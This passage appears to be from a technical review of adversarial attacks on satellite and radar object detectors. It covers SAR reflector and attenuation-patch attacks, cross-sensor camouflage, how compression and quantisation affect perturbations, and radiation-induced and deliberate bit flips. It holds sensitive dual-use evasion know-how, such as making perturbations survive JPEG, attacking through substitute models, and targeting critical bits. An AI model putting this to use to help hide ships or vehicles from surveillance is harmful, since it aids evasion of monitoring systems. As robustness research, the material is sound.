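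*Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) argues that an attacker is unlikely to break into a radar system and edit its images, and should instead place reflecting objects near the target. Researchers still publish image-only attacks, such as *SRAW-Attack* (2026), which warps the finished radar image.

Lemeire and colleagues used software to choose positions and angles for corner reflectors, each made of three metal plates at right angles that send a radar pulse back the way it came. Each plate was 30 cm wide, and each reflector covered a quarter of the compass, so four could cover every direction. The software had no information about where the radar would be when it placed the reflectors. It then calculated their echoes and put them through the normal steps for forming an image.

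The target was a classifier trained to identify ten military vehicles in radar images. Four reflectors made it misclassify 69.1% of the images it had previously got right, and eight raised this to 82.2%. With four reflectors in random positions, still facing four different ways, the figure was only 7.4%. This control shows that placement matters far more than the extra bright spots. But the attack only causes a vehicle to be mislabelled and doesn't hide it. Bright reflectors might even make the vehicle easier for an object detector to find.

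### Dimming a ship

Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, did attack an object detector. Ships usually look bright on radar against dark water, so their method subtracts a pattern from the ship's pixels instead of replacing them:

new image = old image − patch

The patch's average brightness is a fixed fraction τ of the average brightness of the area it covers. The software also keeps the patch's values within two standard deviations of their average. The study doesn't give the value of τ, so it is unclear how much dimmer the ships became.

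To do this in the real world, the attacker would need a jammer that transmits to the radar while the radar is imaging the ship. The radar would receive the jamming signal combined with the ship's echo, and its own software would turn them into the dimmed image.

Weakening a ship's radar echo with a jamming signal would require very precise timing, because the two signals add as waves. If the echo has a strength of 1 and the jamming a strength of 0.4, they combine to 0.6 only when they are exactly opposed. If the jamming is a quarter of a cycle off, the result is 1.08, slightly brighter than the ship alone. At a wavelength of 3.1 cm, a quarter of a cycle is 8 mm of travel. The jammer would also have to match the separate echoes from many parts of a moving ship.

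The tests used 100 randomly chosen images from SAR-Ship-Dataset, a collection with 39,729 labeled ships. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector, a medium-sized YOLOv5.

| Attack | mAP | Ships missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 4.0% | 0.04 |
| DPatch | 90.4% | 6.5% | 0.05 |
| RobustDPatch | 92.2% | 8.7% | 0.14 |
| AdvPatch | 64.0% | 30.4% | 0.67 |
| Attenuation patch | 37.2% | 41.3% | 1.02 |

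The third effect was lower confidence, but the study charts only its share of the failures and doesn't report the average drop in confidence. The patch also lowered mAP on five YOLO models that the attacker hadn't used.

The attenuation patch had an advantage over the other three because the software used the hand-drawn boxes to place it on the ships. The others went in random places and must often have missed the ships. There is also no control in which the ships are dimmed evenly by the same amount, so the figures don't separate the effect of the pattern from that of a weaker echo. The detector still found almost 59% of the ships. It also reported about one false ship per image, which is a problem for someone trying to hide, although some of these may be badly placed boxes around the real ships.

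Zhang and colleagues used images from real radars but altered them only in software and transmitted no jamming signal. In a review of the field, Lemeire and colleagues found that nobody had physically demonstrated this kind of attack on a radar system.

### Fooling two sensors at once

Several teams have tried to use one object to fool detectors on both visible and thermal images. In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) cut shapes from white insulating material, because both kinds of camera can record an outline. They scored each shape on the detector it fooled less, so a shape that fooled only one would score poorly. They report success rates above 80% for hiding pedestrians. But they designed each shape for a particular image, and Long and colleagues show one such shape failing on a different vehicle.

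In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made clothes from 25 mm squares of either printed fabric or aluminium film. The film looks cold to a thermal camera, but its visible colour is fixed, so a square used for the thermal pattern can't also be used for the printed one. The clothes hid people 99.6% of the time in software and 71.0% when worn. The team tested systems that merge the visible and thermal images before, during or after detection, and systems that keep them separate.

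The board by Long and colleagues is the closest of these to overhead detection. It is 1.2 metres square and lies on a car roof. They filmed it from drones with visible and thermal cameras, and report that it worked from 10 to 100 metres away. The board hid cars from the visible detector 71.5% of the time and from the thermal detector 75.6% of the time, compared with at most 5.5% and 10.9% for plain boards in five colours. They present this as a real-world test, but the 71.5% matches a result from their software tests, so it may not be a separate measurement.

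To design the board, the researchers photographed printed colours with both cameras and trained a small network to predict how bright each colour would look in infrared. The table shows the results of software tests against YOLOv5 with and without this step. The last two columns are calculations that assume the two detectors fail independently.

| Pattern | Hidden from visible | Hidden from thermal | Hidden from both | Hidden from at least one |
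|---|---|---|---|---|
| With colour-to-infrared prediction | 69.2% | 73.8% | 51% | 92% |
| Without it | 41.3% | 20.7% | 9% | 53% |

Whether a second sensor helps depends on how the system combines the results. If it reports a car when either detector finds one, the attacker has to fool both, and the attack's success rate falls to 51% even for the better pattern. If both detectors must agree, fooling one is enough, and the success rate rises to 92%. Requiring agreement does protect against false objects, because the attacker has to fake the object in both images. Accepting a detection from either sensor is therefore better for an operator worried about hidden ships, though it produces more false alarms.

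None of these tests paired a camera with radar, a combination that would probably be harder to fool. Paint barely changes a radar echo, and a 30 cm corner reflector would cover only about one pixel in a high-resolution satellite photograph, so the attacker would need a separate measure for each sensor. However, a ship has room for both, and they wouldn't interfere with each other.

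## Raw images, compression and small models on the satellite

Researchers usually design attacks using clean, corrected images and test them on full-precision (32-bit) networks running on powerful graphics processors. A detector on a satellite may instead process raw images with a smaller, 8-bit network. These differences could help or hurt an attacker, and few experiments have measured which.

### Detecting objects without correcting the image

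Dorise and colleagues designed TriCCOT to work directly on raw images, because correcting them on the satellite takes time and computing power. First, a small network proposes boxes. The software then adjusts each box, usually enlarging it, based on the errors this network made on a separate set of images. About 85% of objects should then lie entirely inside their boxes. A second network labels the part of the image inside each box.

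The 85% figure holds only if new images resemble the ones used to set the adjustment, and an attacker's images may not. Someone hiding a ship would also only need to fool the first network, because the second processes only the crops that the first proposes.

The team tested six detectors on DIOR, on a copy of DIOR with simulated blur and sensor noise, and on 282 real raw images from the VENµS satellite, cut into 4,238 pieces. These are the mAP scores:

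| Detector | DIOR | DIOR with blur and noise | Real raw images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriCCOT | 76.5% | 74.8% | 25.3% |
| YOLOX-S | 78.7% | 72.6% | 20.0% |
| NanoDet-Plus | 75.3% | 70.0% | 21.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 74.8% | 69.2% | 18.2% |
| RT-DETR | 82.1% | 80.3% | 29.7% |
| DETR | 49.9% | 49.1% | 8.6% |

RT-DETR was the most accurate, but it uses operations that the team's satellite-type accelerator doesn't support. On the same scenes, blur and noise lowered the detectors' scores by only 1 to 6 points. Scores on real raw images are far lower, but the lack of correction may not be the main reason. The raw-image dataset has different classes and only 3,813 training images, compared with 18,000 for DIOR, and the team did not test a corrected version of it.

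The team tested the speed of an 8-bit version of TriCCOT on a Versal VCK190, a development board for a chip space engineers favour for its radiation tolerance. TriCCOT processed a 640-by-640-pixel tile in 35.5 milliseconds, or about 28 tiles per second, using 25 watts. YOLOX-S took 74.1 milliseconds. These times exclude 44.3 milliseconds of image preparation. If preparation and detection ran one after the other, TriCCOT would take about 57 seconds instead of 25 to process a scene of 290 million pixels, the average in Goudemant and colleagues' ship study. Dorise and colleagues don't report the 8-bit version's accuracy, and they didn't test any attacks.

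### What a raw image does to an attack

The effect of each step depends on where the attack enters. The camera captures a printed patch as part of the scene, while an intruder on the satellite can add a perturbation to the raw image after capture.

| Step | Small whole-image perturbation | Patch in the scene | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Mostly preserved | Bold patterns preserved, faint shades weakened | Inferred; one related test on ordinary photographs |
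| Misaligned colour bands | Preserved, unless software realigns the bands afterwards | Fine coloured detail weakened | Inferred |
| Missing correction | Weakened if designed on corrected images | Probably weakened if designed on corrected images | Inferred |
| Tiling | Weakened if the attacker has the wrong grid | Preserved, except where the grid cuts it | Inferred |
| Lossy compression | Weakened, unless the attacker allows for it | Mostly preserved | Measured for perturbations on small photographs; inferred for patches |

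Sensor noise can be as large as an adversarial perturbation. The simulated noise in the DIOR test is about 2% to 6% of the signal at the darker of two reference brightnesses. For a pixel value of 100, that is about 2 to 6 levels, and Dai and colleagues limited their perturbations to 6 levels.

But noise is random, so its effects on the loss mostly cancel out. In the earlier example, changing all 3.1 million values in a tile by six levels, each in the harmful direction, raised the loss by about 19. Random errors of the same size would move it by about 0.01, because their typical total effect grows only with the square root of their number. A real network doesn't respond this evenly, but the gap is so large that ordinary noise probably does little to cancel a computed perturbation.

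Noise may even help the attacker, because it can lower the detector's confidence in the object. If a ship's confidence score starts at 0.45 instead of 0.90, an attack has to remove only a third of it to reach a threshold of 0.30. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested patches with and without added noise on the everyday photographs of COCO. Faster R-CNN's mAP was 36.9% on clean images, 33.6% with patches, and 20.9% with patches and noise. But the comparison has no score for noise alone, so the noise may have caused most of the drop from 33.6% to 20.9% without making the patch stronger.

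Misaligned bands shift the colours of a pattern relative to one another. If the red band is two pixels away from the blue one, a patch 40 pixels wide (about 12 metres on an airliner, at 30 cm per pixel) would get coloured fringes but stay mostly intact. On a car-roof patch four pixels wide, half of the red pattern would fall outside the blue pattern. An attacker who knew roughly how far the bands shift could include random shifts when designing the patch, as EOT does for angle and light.

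The lack of correction in raw images matters most to an attacker who has only corrected images, which are what sellers usually provide. A pattern designed on corrected images may rely on colours and contrasts that the raw image doesn't have. Woo and Lee cite work on physical patches in which differences between cameras' image processing strongly affected how reliably the attack worked. This indirectly supports the same concern about satellites.

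Tiling makes an attack less predictable. A randomly placed grid of non-overlapping tiles cuts through a patch 40 pixels wide about 8% of the time if the tiles are 1,024 pixels wide, and 12% of the time if they are 640. One tile might then contain most of an aircraft but only a small part of the patch. Attackers compute a whole-image perturbation for particular tiles, so it may lose some of its effect if the satellite starts its grid elsewhere and each object appears in a new position with different surroundings.

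### JPEG and the attacker's reply

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of broad and fine patterns. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result, which is multiplied by the same step size when the file is opened. The steps are usually larger for fine patterns. For example, if a perturbation adds a fine pattern with a strength of 20 and the step is 60, the result of 0.33 rounds to zero and the pattern disappears. A broad pattern with a strength of 300 and a step of 16 comes back almost unchanged, at 304.

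Adversarial noise consists largely of fine detail, so JPEG compression tends to remove more of the noise than of the scene. According to Bouhlal and Brust, earlier work found that JPEG lowered the success rates of the FGSM and DeepFool attacks on small photographs and traffic signs. A printed patch should survive compression better because designers usually penalise fine detail when making one, but this is an inference.

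An attacker who expects compression can include it in the optimisation. Rounding normally gives the optimiser no useful gradient, but the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating whether to raise or lower each pixel value. In the example, the optimisation would then account for a strength of 20 disappearing and anything above 30 rounding up to a full step of 60. An attacker who doesn't know the exact compression setting can average over several. JPEG would force the attacker to use a larger or broader perturbation, which might be easier to notice, but it wouldn't rule out the attack.

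Compression can also help expose an attack. Bouhlal and Brust recompressed each image and measured how much it changed, and this measurement was one of the most useful for recognising FGSM. Using it with other image measurements, their classifier caught 2,994 of 3,000 attacked images and raised 14 false alarms on 3,000 clean ones. At that rate, a scene of 327 tiles would produce one or two false alarms. The classifier was trained on the same attack at the same strength, so it might do worse against a different attack method.

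Satellites compress images mainly to send them to the ground, and an onboard detector usually runs before compression. Compression may therefore disrupt an attack on a detector on the ground without protecting one on the satellite.

### What shrinking a network costs

Developers shrink a network by pruning it, which removes the parts that contribute least, and by quantising it, which stores its numbers in fewer bits, usually 8 instead of 32. Capogrosso and Magno (2026), in *TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities*, did both to fit image classifiers onto a microcontroller with 4.2 MB of working memory, similar to the computers on very small satellites. They removed 10% of the filters, then 5% twice, retraining after each cut. The working memory needed by one network, EfficientNet, fell from 16.79 MB to 0.12 MB, and its accuracy on land-cover images fell from 97.56% to 96.24%.

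Across four networks and three datasets, the accuracy loss ranged from 0.4 to 8.6 percentage points. Capogrosso and Magno tested only classification and left detection to future work.

Two other studies did measure how much accuracy detectors lose. Capuano (2025), in *Edge AI for Autonomous Spacecraft*, ran a ship detector on a Jetson Orin Nano and on a PolarFire chip, which also comes in a radiation-tolerant version. Zhang, Latif and Chin, in *Artificial Intelligence on the Edge for Space*, trained a detector on synthetic pictures of a satellite and ran it on Google's Edge TPU, a low-power accelerator. The mAP scores are comparable only within each study, because the second uses a stricter rule for box position.

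| Detector and 8-bit version | mAP, 32-bit | mAP, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Ships, Jetson Orin Nano | 92.7% | 84.3% |
| Ships, PolarFire | 92.7% | 91.6% |
| Spacecraft, quantised after training | 87.5% | 72.4% |
| Spacecraft, trained to expect quantisation | 87.5% | 87.0% |

The same ship detector lost 8.4 points on one device and 1.1 on the other, though both versions used 8-bit numbers. Capuano attributes the difference to the conversion software. So an attacker who knows that a satellite runs an 8-bit copy of a public model still doesn't know exactly which numbers the copy contains.

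Moderate pruning did little harm to the ship detector's accuracy. Removing 30% of its convolutional weights lowered mAP to 88.5%, and retraining brought it back up to 92.3%. Removing 50% without retraining lowered it to 51.1%. Pruning did not make the detector meaningfully faster, because the accelerator still carried out the multiplications by zero.

### Why rounding is a weak defence

Quantisation replaces each number r with a whole number q:

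q = r/S + Z, rounded to the nearest whole number

Here S is the size of one step and Z is the whole number that represents zero. Suppose the values in one layer run from −4.0 to 6.2. With 8 bits there are 255 steps, so S is 10.2 ÷ 255 = 0.04, and Z is −28. A value of 1.00 becomes 25 − 28 = −3. If a perturbation raises it to 1.01, the formula gives −2.75, which also rounds to −3, so the change disappears. If the perturbation raises it to 1.03, the formula gives −2.25, which rounds to −2. That represents 1.04, so rounding increases the change from 0.03 to 0.04.

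A network has many thousands of such values. If they are spread evenly between the steps, raising all of them by 0.01 pushes about a quarter of them over a rounding boundary. Each of those jumps by 0.04, so the average change is still about 0.01. Rounding removes the perturbation from most individual values but preserves much of its combined effect.

Quantization also hides the gradient. It turns a smooth function into a staircase, where the slope is zero on each step and undefined at the edges, so an attack that relies on slopes has no direction to follow. In *David and Goliath* (2024), one attack on an 8-bit classifier didn't change the images at all, and accuracy stayed at 87.50%. Since the images were unchanged, that accuracy isn't evidence that the classifier is robust.

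Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, avoided the problem by attacking a substitute network. They sent 50,000 images to an 8-bit classifier, recorded its labels, and trained a full-precision network to imitate it. The two networks agreed on about five images in six. They then computed FGSM and PGD perturbations of up to 8 grey levels on the substitute and tried them on the 8-bit classifier. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs, fell 47.3 points, from 85.30% to 38.00%. The best existing attack that used the 8-bit model's confidence scores lowered accuracy by only 19.7 points.

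Their attacker needed physical access to the device to send it images, which is impossible for a satellite in orbit. But developers normally train a full-precision network before they quantise it. An intruder who steals that version from the developer's computers has usable gradients and doesn't need to query the satellite.

### From the full model to the small one

A stolen full-precision model is useful to an attacker only if attacks designed on it also work on the 8-bit version. Several searches found no published test of this for object detectors, on satellite images or any others, and the closest evidence comes from classifiers.

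Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *TriQDef*, designed patches on full-precision networks and tested them on quantised ones, again with the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The table gives success rates for two ways of making a patch, called LAVAN and GAP, on two of their four networks:

| Network and patch | 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, LAVAN | 86.4% | 83.2% | 76.2% | 73.1% |
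| ResNet-56, GAP | 84.4% | 56.7% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| VGG-16, LAVAN | 87.2% | 84.7% | 78.3% | 76.7% |
| VGG-16, GAP | 95.7% | 64.2% | 52.0% | 48.9% |

Guesmi and colleagues conclude that patches remain highly effective after quantisation. That is true of LAVAN, which lost at most 3.5 points at 8 bits. GAP lost between 25 and 36 points across the four networks, so the result depends heavily on how the attacker makes the patch. The quantised networks had also gone through training of their own, and some of the loss may come from their different weights instead of the rounding. (*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) also reports that patches survive quantisation, but its figures for VGG-16 are identical to these, so it isn't independent evidence.)

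Guesmi and colleagues also compared the gradients of full-precision and quantised networks. The gradients had a similarity of only about 0.05 when compared pixel by pixel, where 1 is a perfect match, but about 0.81 when compared by texture. This may explain why a patch, which relies on larger shapes, can transfer between the two kinds of network better than a faint perturbation that needs the right sign at every pixel.

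Pruning may disrupt transfer attacks more than quantisation does. *AERIAL* (2026) tested small networks that classify brain-wave recordings, a task very different from detecting objects in satellite images. Attacks transferred between 32-bit and 8-bit networks about as well as between 32-bit networks. Removing half of the weights made attacks transfer less well in both directions, but the pruned network was as vulnerable as before to an attacker who had a copy of it.

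Small detectors can be easy to fool even without quantisation. Hartnett and colleagues noted that they had not tested the small models that run on edge devices. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, have since tested eleven compact models on photographs of people, using patches designed with full knowledge of each model and added by software. Among images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey patch, the attack patches fooled YOLO11s (9.5 million parameters) on 78.3% and the larger YOLO-World on 18.2%.

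Five of the eleven were vision-language models, the same broad type as the Gemma 3 model on the YAM-9 satellite. Their failure rates ranged from 9.2% to 57.7%, so switching to this type of model doesn't reliably protect an operator. Some rarely returned an empty answer and instead drew a box in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues consider this potentially more dangerous, because the rest of the system can detect a missing box. That makes sense when there should be one person to find. In a search for ships, an empty result is normal, so a missing box is probably harder to notice than a misplaced one.

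### Attacks on flight-type hardware

A brief search found no adversarial attack on a detector running on radiation-tolerant or flight-ready hardware, though it could easily have missed one. The nearest tests used boards from Nvidia's Jetson line, which the Pelican satellites also carry. Bouhlal and Brust tested their attacked ship images on a Jetson AGX Orin developer kit. Converting the network to 16-bit numbers reduced its performance, so they used the original version. *PatchBlock* (2026) tested patches against person detection on the Jetson Orin and the smaller Orin Nano. In the worst case, the patches lowered average precision to 14.28%.

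The chip may matter less than the software that converts the network for it. In *AERIAL*, a simulation of 8-bit arithmetic accurately predicted how the converted networks behaved under attack on a real processor. If this also holds for detectors, researchers could learn most of what they need by simulating the exact 8-bit file that a satellite runs, without the satellite's hardware. The simulation would still leave out the bit errors that radiation causes in orbit.

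## Radiation, heat and ageing in orbit

In orbit, energetic particles hit both the camera and the computer. Damage to the camera changes the image the detector receives, and faults in the computer change the detector itself. Either can make the detector miss a ship even without an attack, and either might also change how well an attack works.

### Damage to the camera

Protons gradually damage an image sensor, increasing its dark current, a signal that appears even without light. The worst pixels become hot pixels, which always look too bright. A particle crossing the sensor can also leave a streak in a single image. Software can subtract the dark signal and ignore known bad pixels. But Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics*, note that proton damage also produces pixels that switch between states. A fixed list of bad pixels would probably miss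 some of these.

Temperature affects the focus. The same review cites images from MESSENGER, a NASA probe that orbited Mercury, in which the camera's focal length varied with temperature. In a large telescope, a tiny focus error causes a lot of blur:

width of blur = focus error × telescope opening ÷ focal length

In a telescope with a 1-metre aperture and a focal length of 8 metres, a focus error of 0.1 mm spreads each point of light over 0.0125 mm. That is 2.6 pixels on a sensor with 4.82-micrometre pixels, or almost 80 cm of ground in a 30 cm image. The roof patch of Du and colleagues, about 4 by 3 pixels at that resolution, would largely blend into the car. A plain square 3 metres wide would still have a clean centre. The blur would also make the car harder to detect, so it wouldn't necessarily help the operator.

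Lange, Fontana and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Space*, simulated camera damage for three networks that mark clouds in satellite images. They added hot pixels, dark current and streaks to 50 images at increasing strengths. Hot pixels had a fairly mild effect, while dark current and streaks did more harm. The hot-pixel result may not apply to small objects, because a cloud can cover thousands of pixels and a small boat only a few dozen.

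### Faults in the computer

A single-event upset changes one or more stored bits, and its effect depends on what those bits were for.

| Where the upset occurs | Likely effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A weight | The detector uses a wrong number for every image | Until software reloads or repairs the model |
| An intermediate value | The result for one tile may be wrong | Usually one tile |
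| Control logic | The processor hangs, or many calculations go wrong at once | Until a restart or repair |

A hang is easy to notice, and many computers have a watchdog that restarts them. A wrong weight is harder to notice because the network keeps running and returns bounding boxes as usual.

Heat limits how much the processor can do. There is no air outside the spacecraft to carry heat away, so it has to be conducted through the structure and radiated into space. If the processor can't lose heat fast enough, it has to slow down or pause, and the detector processes fewer tiles. Radiation in orbit also wears out electronics. Lange and colleagues cite a test that gave the small Jetson Nano board an expected life of at most two years in low orbit.

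### What one flipped bit does

A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for its sign, eight for an exponent that sets its size, and 23 for its digits. Lange and colleagues give the example of a weight of about 12.38, which is 1.55 × 2³. The computer adds 127 to the exponent, 3, and stores 130, or 10000010 in binary. If a particle flips the third bit from the left, the stored exponent becomes 10100010, or 162, and the weight becomes 1.55 × 2³⁵, or about 53 billion.

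A bit flip can change a weight stored as an 8-bit integer by only a limited amount. If each step is worth 0.04, a weight of 1.00 is stored as 25, or 00011001. Flipping the last bit gives 24, so the weight becomes 0.96. Flipping the first bit, which holds the sign, gives −103, so the weight becomes −4.12. This is a serious error, but the value is still within the range the format allows for ordinary weights.

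Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, measured how much of the total damage came from each bit in small 8-bit networks. The sign bit accounted for 55.5%, the next bit for 31.6%, and the other six together for 12.8%.

Even a huge floating-point error can be harmless. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so a sum of minus 53 billion becomes zero. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 shrinks the weight instead, and the output may barely depend on that weight. But 8-bit networks can still have large errors, because they usually store the size of the step between values as a floating-point number, and a flip in that number can rescale a whole group of weights.

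### From an upset rate to flips per day

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing*, use a rate of 4.76 × 10⁻⁷ upsets per bit per day, which comes from memory chips on the JASON-2 satellite. Their 8-bit version of the detector YOLOv5, with some protection added, takes up about 20 MB, or 160 million bits. The expected number of flips is

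160,000,000 × 0.000000476 ≈ 76 per day

Published rates vary widely. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate for low orbit almost a thousand times lower. The table applies four rates to the same 20 MB model.

| Source and conditions | Upsets per bit per day | Flips in 20 MB |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Qiu and colleagues, memory on JASON-2 | 4.76 × 10⁻⁷ | 76 per day |
| Ma and Bloom, low orbit | 10⁻⁶ | 160 per day |
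| Tedeschi and colleagues, low orbit | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | One every 12 or 13 days |
| Tedeschi and colleagues, extreme solar event in geostationary orbit | 10⁻² | 1.6 million per day |

Much of this range probably comes from differences between memory chips. JASON-2 also flew at 1,336 km, where the region of intense radiation over the South Atlantic is larger than at 657 km. An operator would need a rate measured for their own chip and orbit, because the rates in the first and third rows would require very different precautions.

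### Experiments on detectors and cloud maps

Wang, Qiu and colleagues used a ground copy of the computer on Chaohu-1, a Chinese radar satellite launched in 2022. They measured speed on this computer, which has a Jetson Xavier NX board, and simulated radiation with an emulator. The emulator picks neighbouring cells in a memory chip, identifies which parts of the running network they hold, and flips those bits. A typical set of 200 flips had 142 single flips and 22 clusters of two to eight bits.

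One study tested YOLOv5 on the aerial images of DOTA with 100, 200 and 500 bit flips, running each test 500 times. The detector's mAP was 76.8% without faults. With 500 flips, it dropped by 10% or more in 4.8% of the runs, and it fell to 60.6% in the worst run. Most sets of 500 flips did little harm, but a single flip in the wrong place could make the detector miss or misidentify objects. The most sensitive bits were mainly in the first few layers and some of the middle ones.

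Networks that label whole scenes were more fragile. One fell from 92% accuracy to 2.2% after 100 flips. The same study compared three ways of flipping 100 bits in that network, over 1,000 trials:

| How the bits were chosen | Reported loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Emulator, single flips and clusters | 47.8% to 96.1% |
| Emulator, single flips only | 31.3% to 56.2% |
| Random flips in the network, without the emulator | 0.9% to 1.4% |

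The first two ranges probably describe bad runs, because most runs with 500 flips lost less than 10%. The gap between the last two rows is still surprising, since both use scattered single flips. One possible reason is that the file in memory also contains scale factors and other settings, which a test on the weights alone would leave out.

Brown (2026), in *The Reliability of YOLO Object Detection on the AMD Versal*, studied faults in the Versal chip's programmable logic. The wiring of this logic depends on bits in a configuration memory, so a flipped bit there changes the circuit itself. Brown trained several sizes of YOLO on RarePlanes, a set of satellite images of aircraft, and injected random faults into this memory. With AMD's standard accelerator design, up to 9% of the faults caused a hang or a wrong output without any warning. With a custom design, 2.55% of the faults had an effect.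 Brown also tested the standard design in a proton beam to check how well the injected faults predicted its behaviour.

The percentages in Brown's thesis are shares of faults, not of missed aircraft. The difference between 9% and 2.55% also doesn't show that the custom design is safer overall, because the designs may differ in size and speed. *Proton single-event effects tolerance testing of a vision processing unit* (Badat, 2025) reports another proton-beam test of a detector, YOLOv7-tiny running on Intel's Myriad X chip. Both experiments show that detectors can be tested under real radiation, but neither included an attack.

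Most research on onboard models has not measured the effect of radiation. Lange and colleagues reviewed 63 papers, and the word "radiation" does not appear in 29 of them. Only three evaluated a way to make models withstand natural hazards. Seven reported tests in orbit but had no comparison without the hazards, so a good result doesn't show how much harm radiation did.

They also ran their own tests on the three cloud-marking networks, flipping one bit at a time in each of 44 layers. They repeated this 50 times for each layer and each type of bit (exponent, sign or digits), for a total of 19,800 flips. Most flips had a negligible effect. Exponent flips did the most damage, especially in the first and last layers, while flips in the digits sometimes improved the results slightly.

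Lange and colleagues conclude that some earlier work exaggerated the danger. One earlier study had made a classifier no better than a coin toss by flipping 700 bits, but the engineers Lange's team consulted thought that many flips unlikely. The likelihood depends on the memory and on how often the operator repairs it. The 20 MB detector would collect 700 flips in about nine days at the JASON-2 rate, but would take 24 years at the lowest rate in the table.

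### Repair and protection

The simplest repair is to reload the model regularly from a protected copy. This doesn't prevent upsets, but it limits how long they last.

The YOLOv5 results allow a rough estimate of the benefit of reloading, assuming that a single critical bit caused each harmful run. If 500 random flips cause harm 4.8% of the time, about 16,000 of the 160 million bits would be critical, or one in 10,000. At 76 flips a day, a critical bit would flip about every 133 days. The table shows the effect of different reload intervals.

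| Reload every | Flips just before a reload | Share of time with a critical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 3 | 0.02% |
| Day | 76 | 0.4% |
| Week | 533 | 2.6% |
| 30 days | 2,285 | 10% |

The estimate leaves out cumulative damage from many small errors and assumes the protected copy stays intact. But it suggests a daily reload would remove most of the problem for this detector, even at a fairly high upset rate.

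Error-correcting memory repairs bit flips as they happen. A common type adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, and can correct one wrong bit in each group or detect two. Many cheap commercial computers don't have it. Software can also correct flips, but Wang, Qiu and colleagues calculate that correcting one bit in every byte would take 62.5% more memory. A single particle can also flip more bits in a group than the code can correct.

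Triple redundancy can protect a circuit by having three copies do the same calculation and using the majority result, which takes about three times the area and power. Brown found that this reduced the share of harmful faults in the custom design from 2.55% to about 0.5% or 0.6%. Tedeschi and colleagues designed an accelerator that always has three copies of its small controller but can switch duplication of its main calculations on and off. With duplication on, faulty runs fell by 96% and speed fell by 48%. An operator could turn duplication on for avoiding collisions and off for ordinary images.

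Developers can also change the network. Wang, Qiu and colleagues replaced ReLU with a function that grows slowly and returns zero above a set limit, so a very large value can't spread through the layers. They also let the network stop early when it is confident, so later errors have less chance to affect the result. With both changes, no run lost 10% or more when bit flips landed anywhere in the network's memory. With 500 flips, YOLOv5's worst-case mAP was 72.6%, compared with 60.6% without protection.

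In work published in October 2026, Ma and Bloom train a self-repairing network so that each row of its weights is close to a mixture of up to 32 smooth wave patterns. When the network runs, the software fits these patterns to each row, looks for values that don't fit, and recalculates them from the rest. For example, if a row reads 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 5.4, 0.5, the software would replace 5.4 with something near 0.4.

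The tests used simulated faults on six tasks in which a network predicts a number, such as a house price or the remaining life of a jet engine. The table shows how much longer a protected network could go between reloads than an unprotected one, as a median across the tasks.

| Error allowed before a reload | Error-correcting memory | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| 5% above normal | 1.62 times as long | 2.04 times as long |
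| 50% above normal | 1.07 times as long | 1.96 times as long |

Self-repair did best when the damage was heavy, but error-correcting memory usually did better when it was light. The 20 MB detector would have only about three flips per million bits after a week, while the tests started at 100 per million or more. So ordinary error correction looks like the better choice for a detector that gets regular reloads. Self-repair also takes 2 to 2.5 times as much calculation in the standard example, and the tested networks had at most about 70,000 weights, far fewer than a typical object detector.

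### Random upsets and deliberate flips

People can also flip bits on purpose. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) lists several methods, including disturbing a chip's voltage, applying electromagnetic interference, and running software that disturbs neighbouring memory cells. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) treats random and deliberate errors as separate problems. The expected number of random errors is the error rate times the number of bits per weight times the number of weights. An attacker can look for the few bits that do the most harm when flipped.

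By the estimate above, a random flip in YOLOv5 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a critical bit. An attacker with a copy of the model could find such a bit in advance and would need to flip only that one, but flipping it requires access to the memory. Disturbing the voltage usually takes equipment next to the chip, and disturbing memory cells through software means running code on the satellite. An intruder who can run code there could probably replace the model file instead. An attacker who only has a printed pattern on a ship's deck has no such access and can't control where particles hit.

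### How faults could help or hinder an attack

Several searches found no study that combined adversarial perturbations with radiation faults in a satellite detector, though one may exist. Lange and colleagues suggested such a study in 2024. The discussion below is therefore reasoning, supported only by tests of image classifiers on the ground.

Faults could make an attack easier by lowering the detector's confidence score for a ship before the adversarial pattern has any effect, and the operator might not notice. *The Impact of Proton-Induced Single Events on Image Classification* (2019), a thesis on a brain-inspired chip, found that upsets changed the balance between false positives and false negatives while overall accuracy stayed the same. A ship detector with this problem could miss more ships but raise fewer false alarms, so a check of its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

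Faults could also make a pattern less effective, because the attacker tunes it to a fault-free model and upsets slightly change the model in orbit. *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues, 2021) used this effect as a defence by running a chip at slightly too low a voltage, which causes occasional errors. The classifiers then gave the right label for 50% to 55% of attacked images on average, and the errors affected ordinary images much less. The paper also compared each result with an error-free run and treated any difference as a sign of attack, which caught 77% of attacked images on one network and 90% on another.

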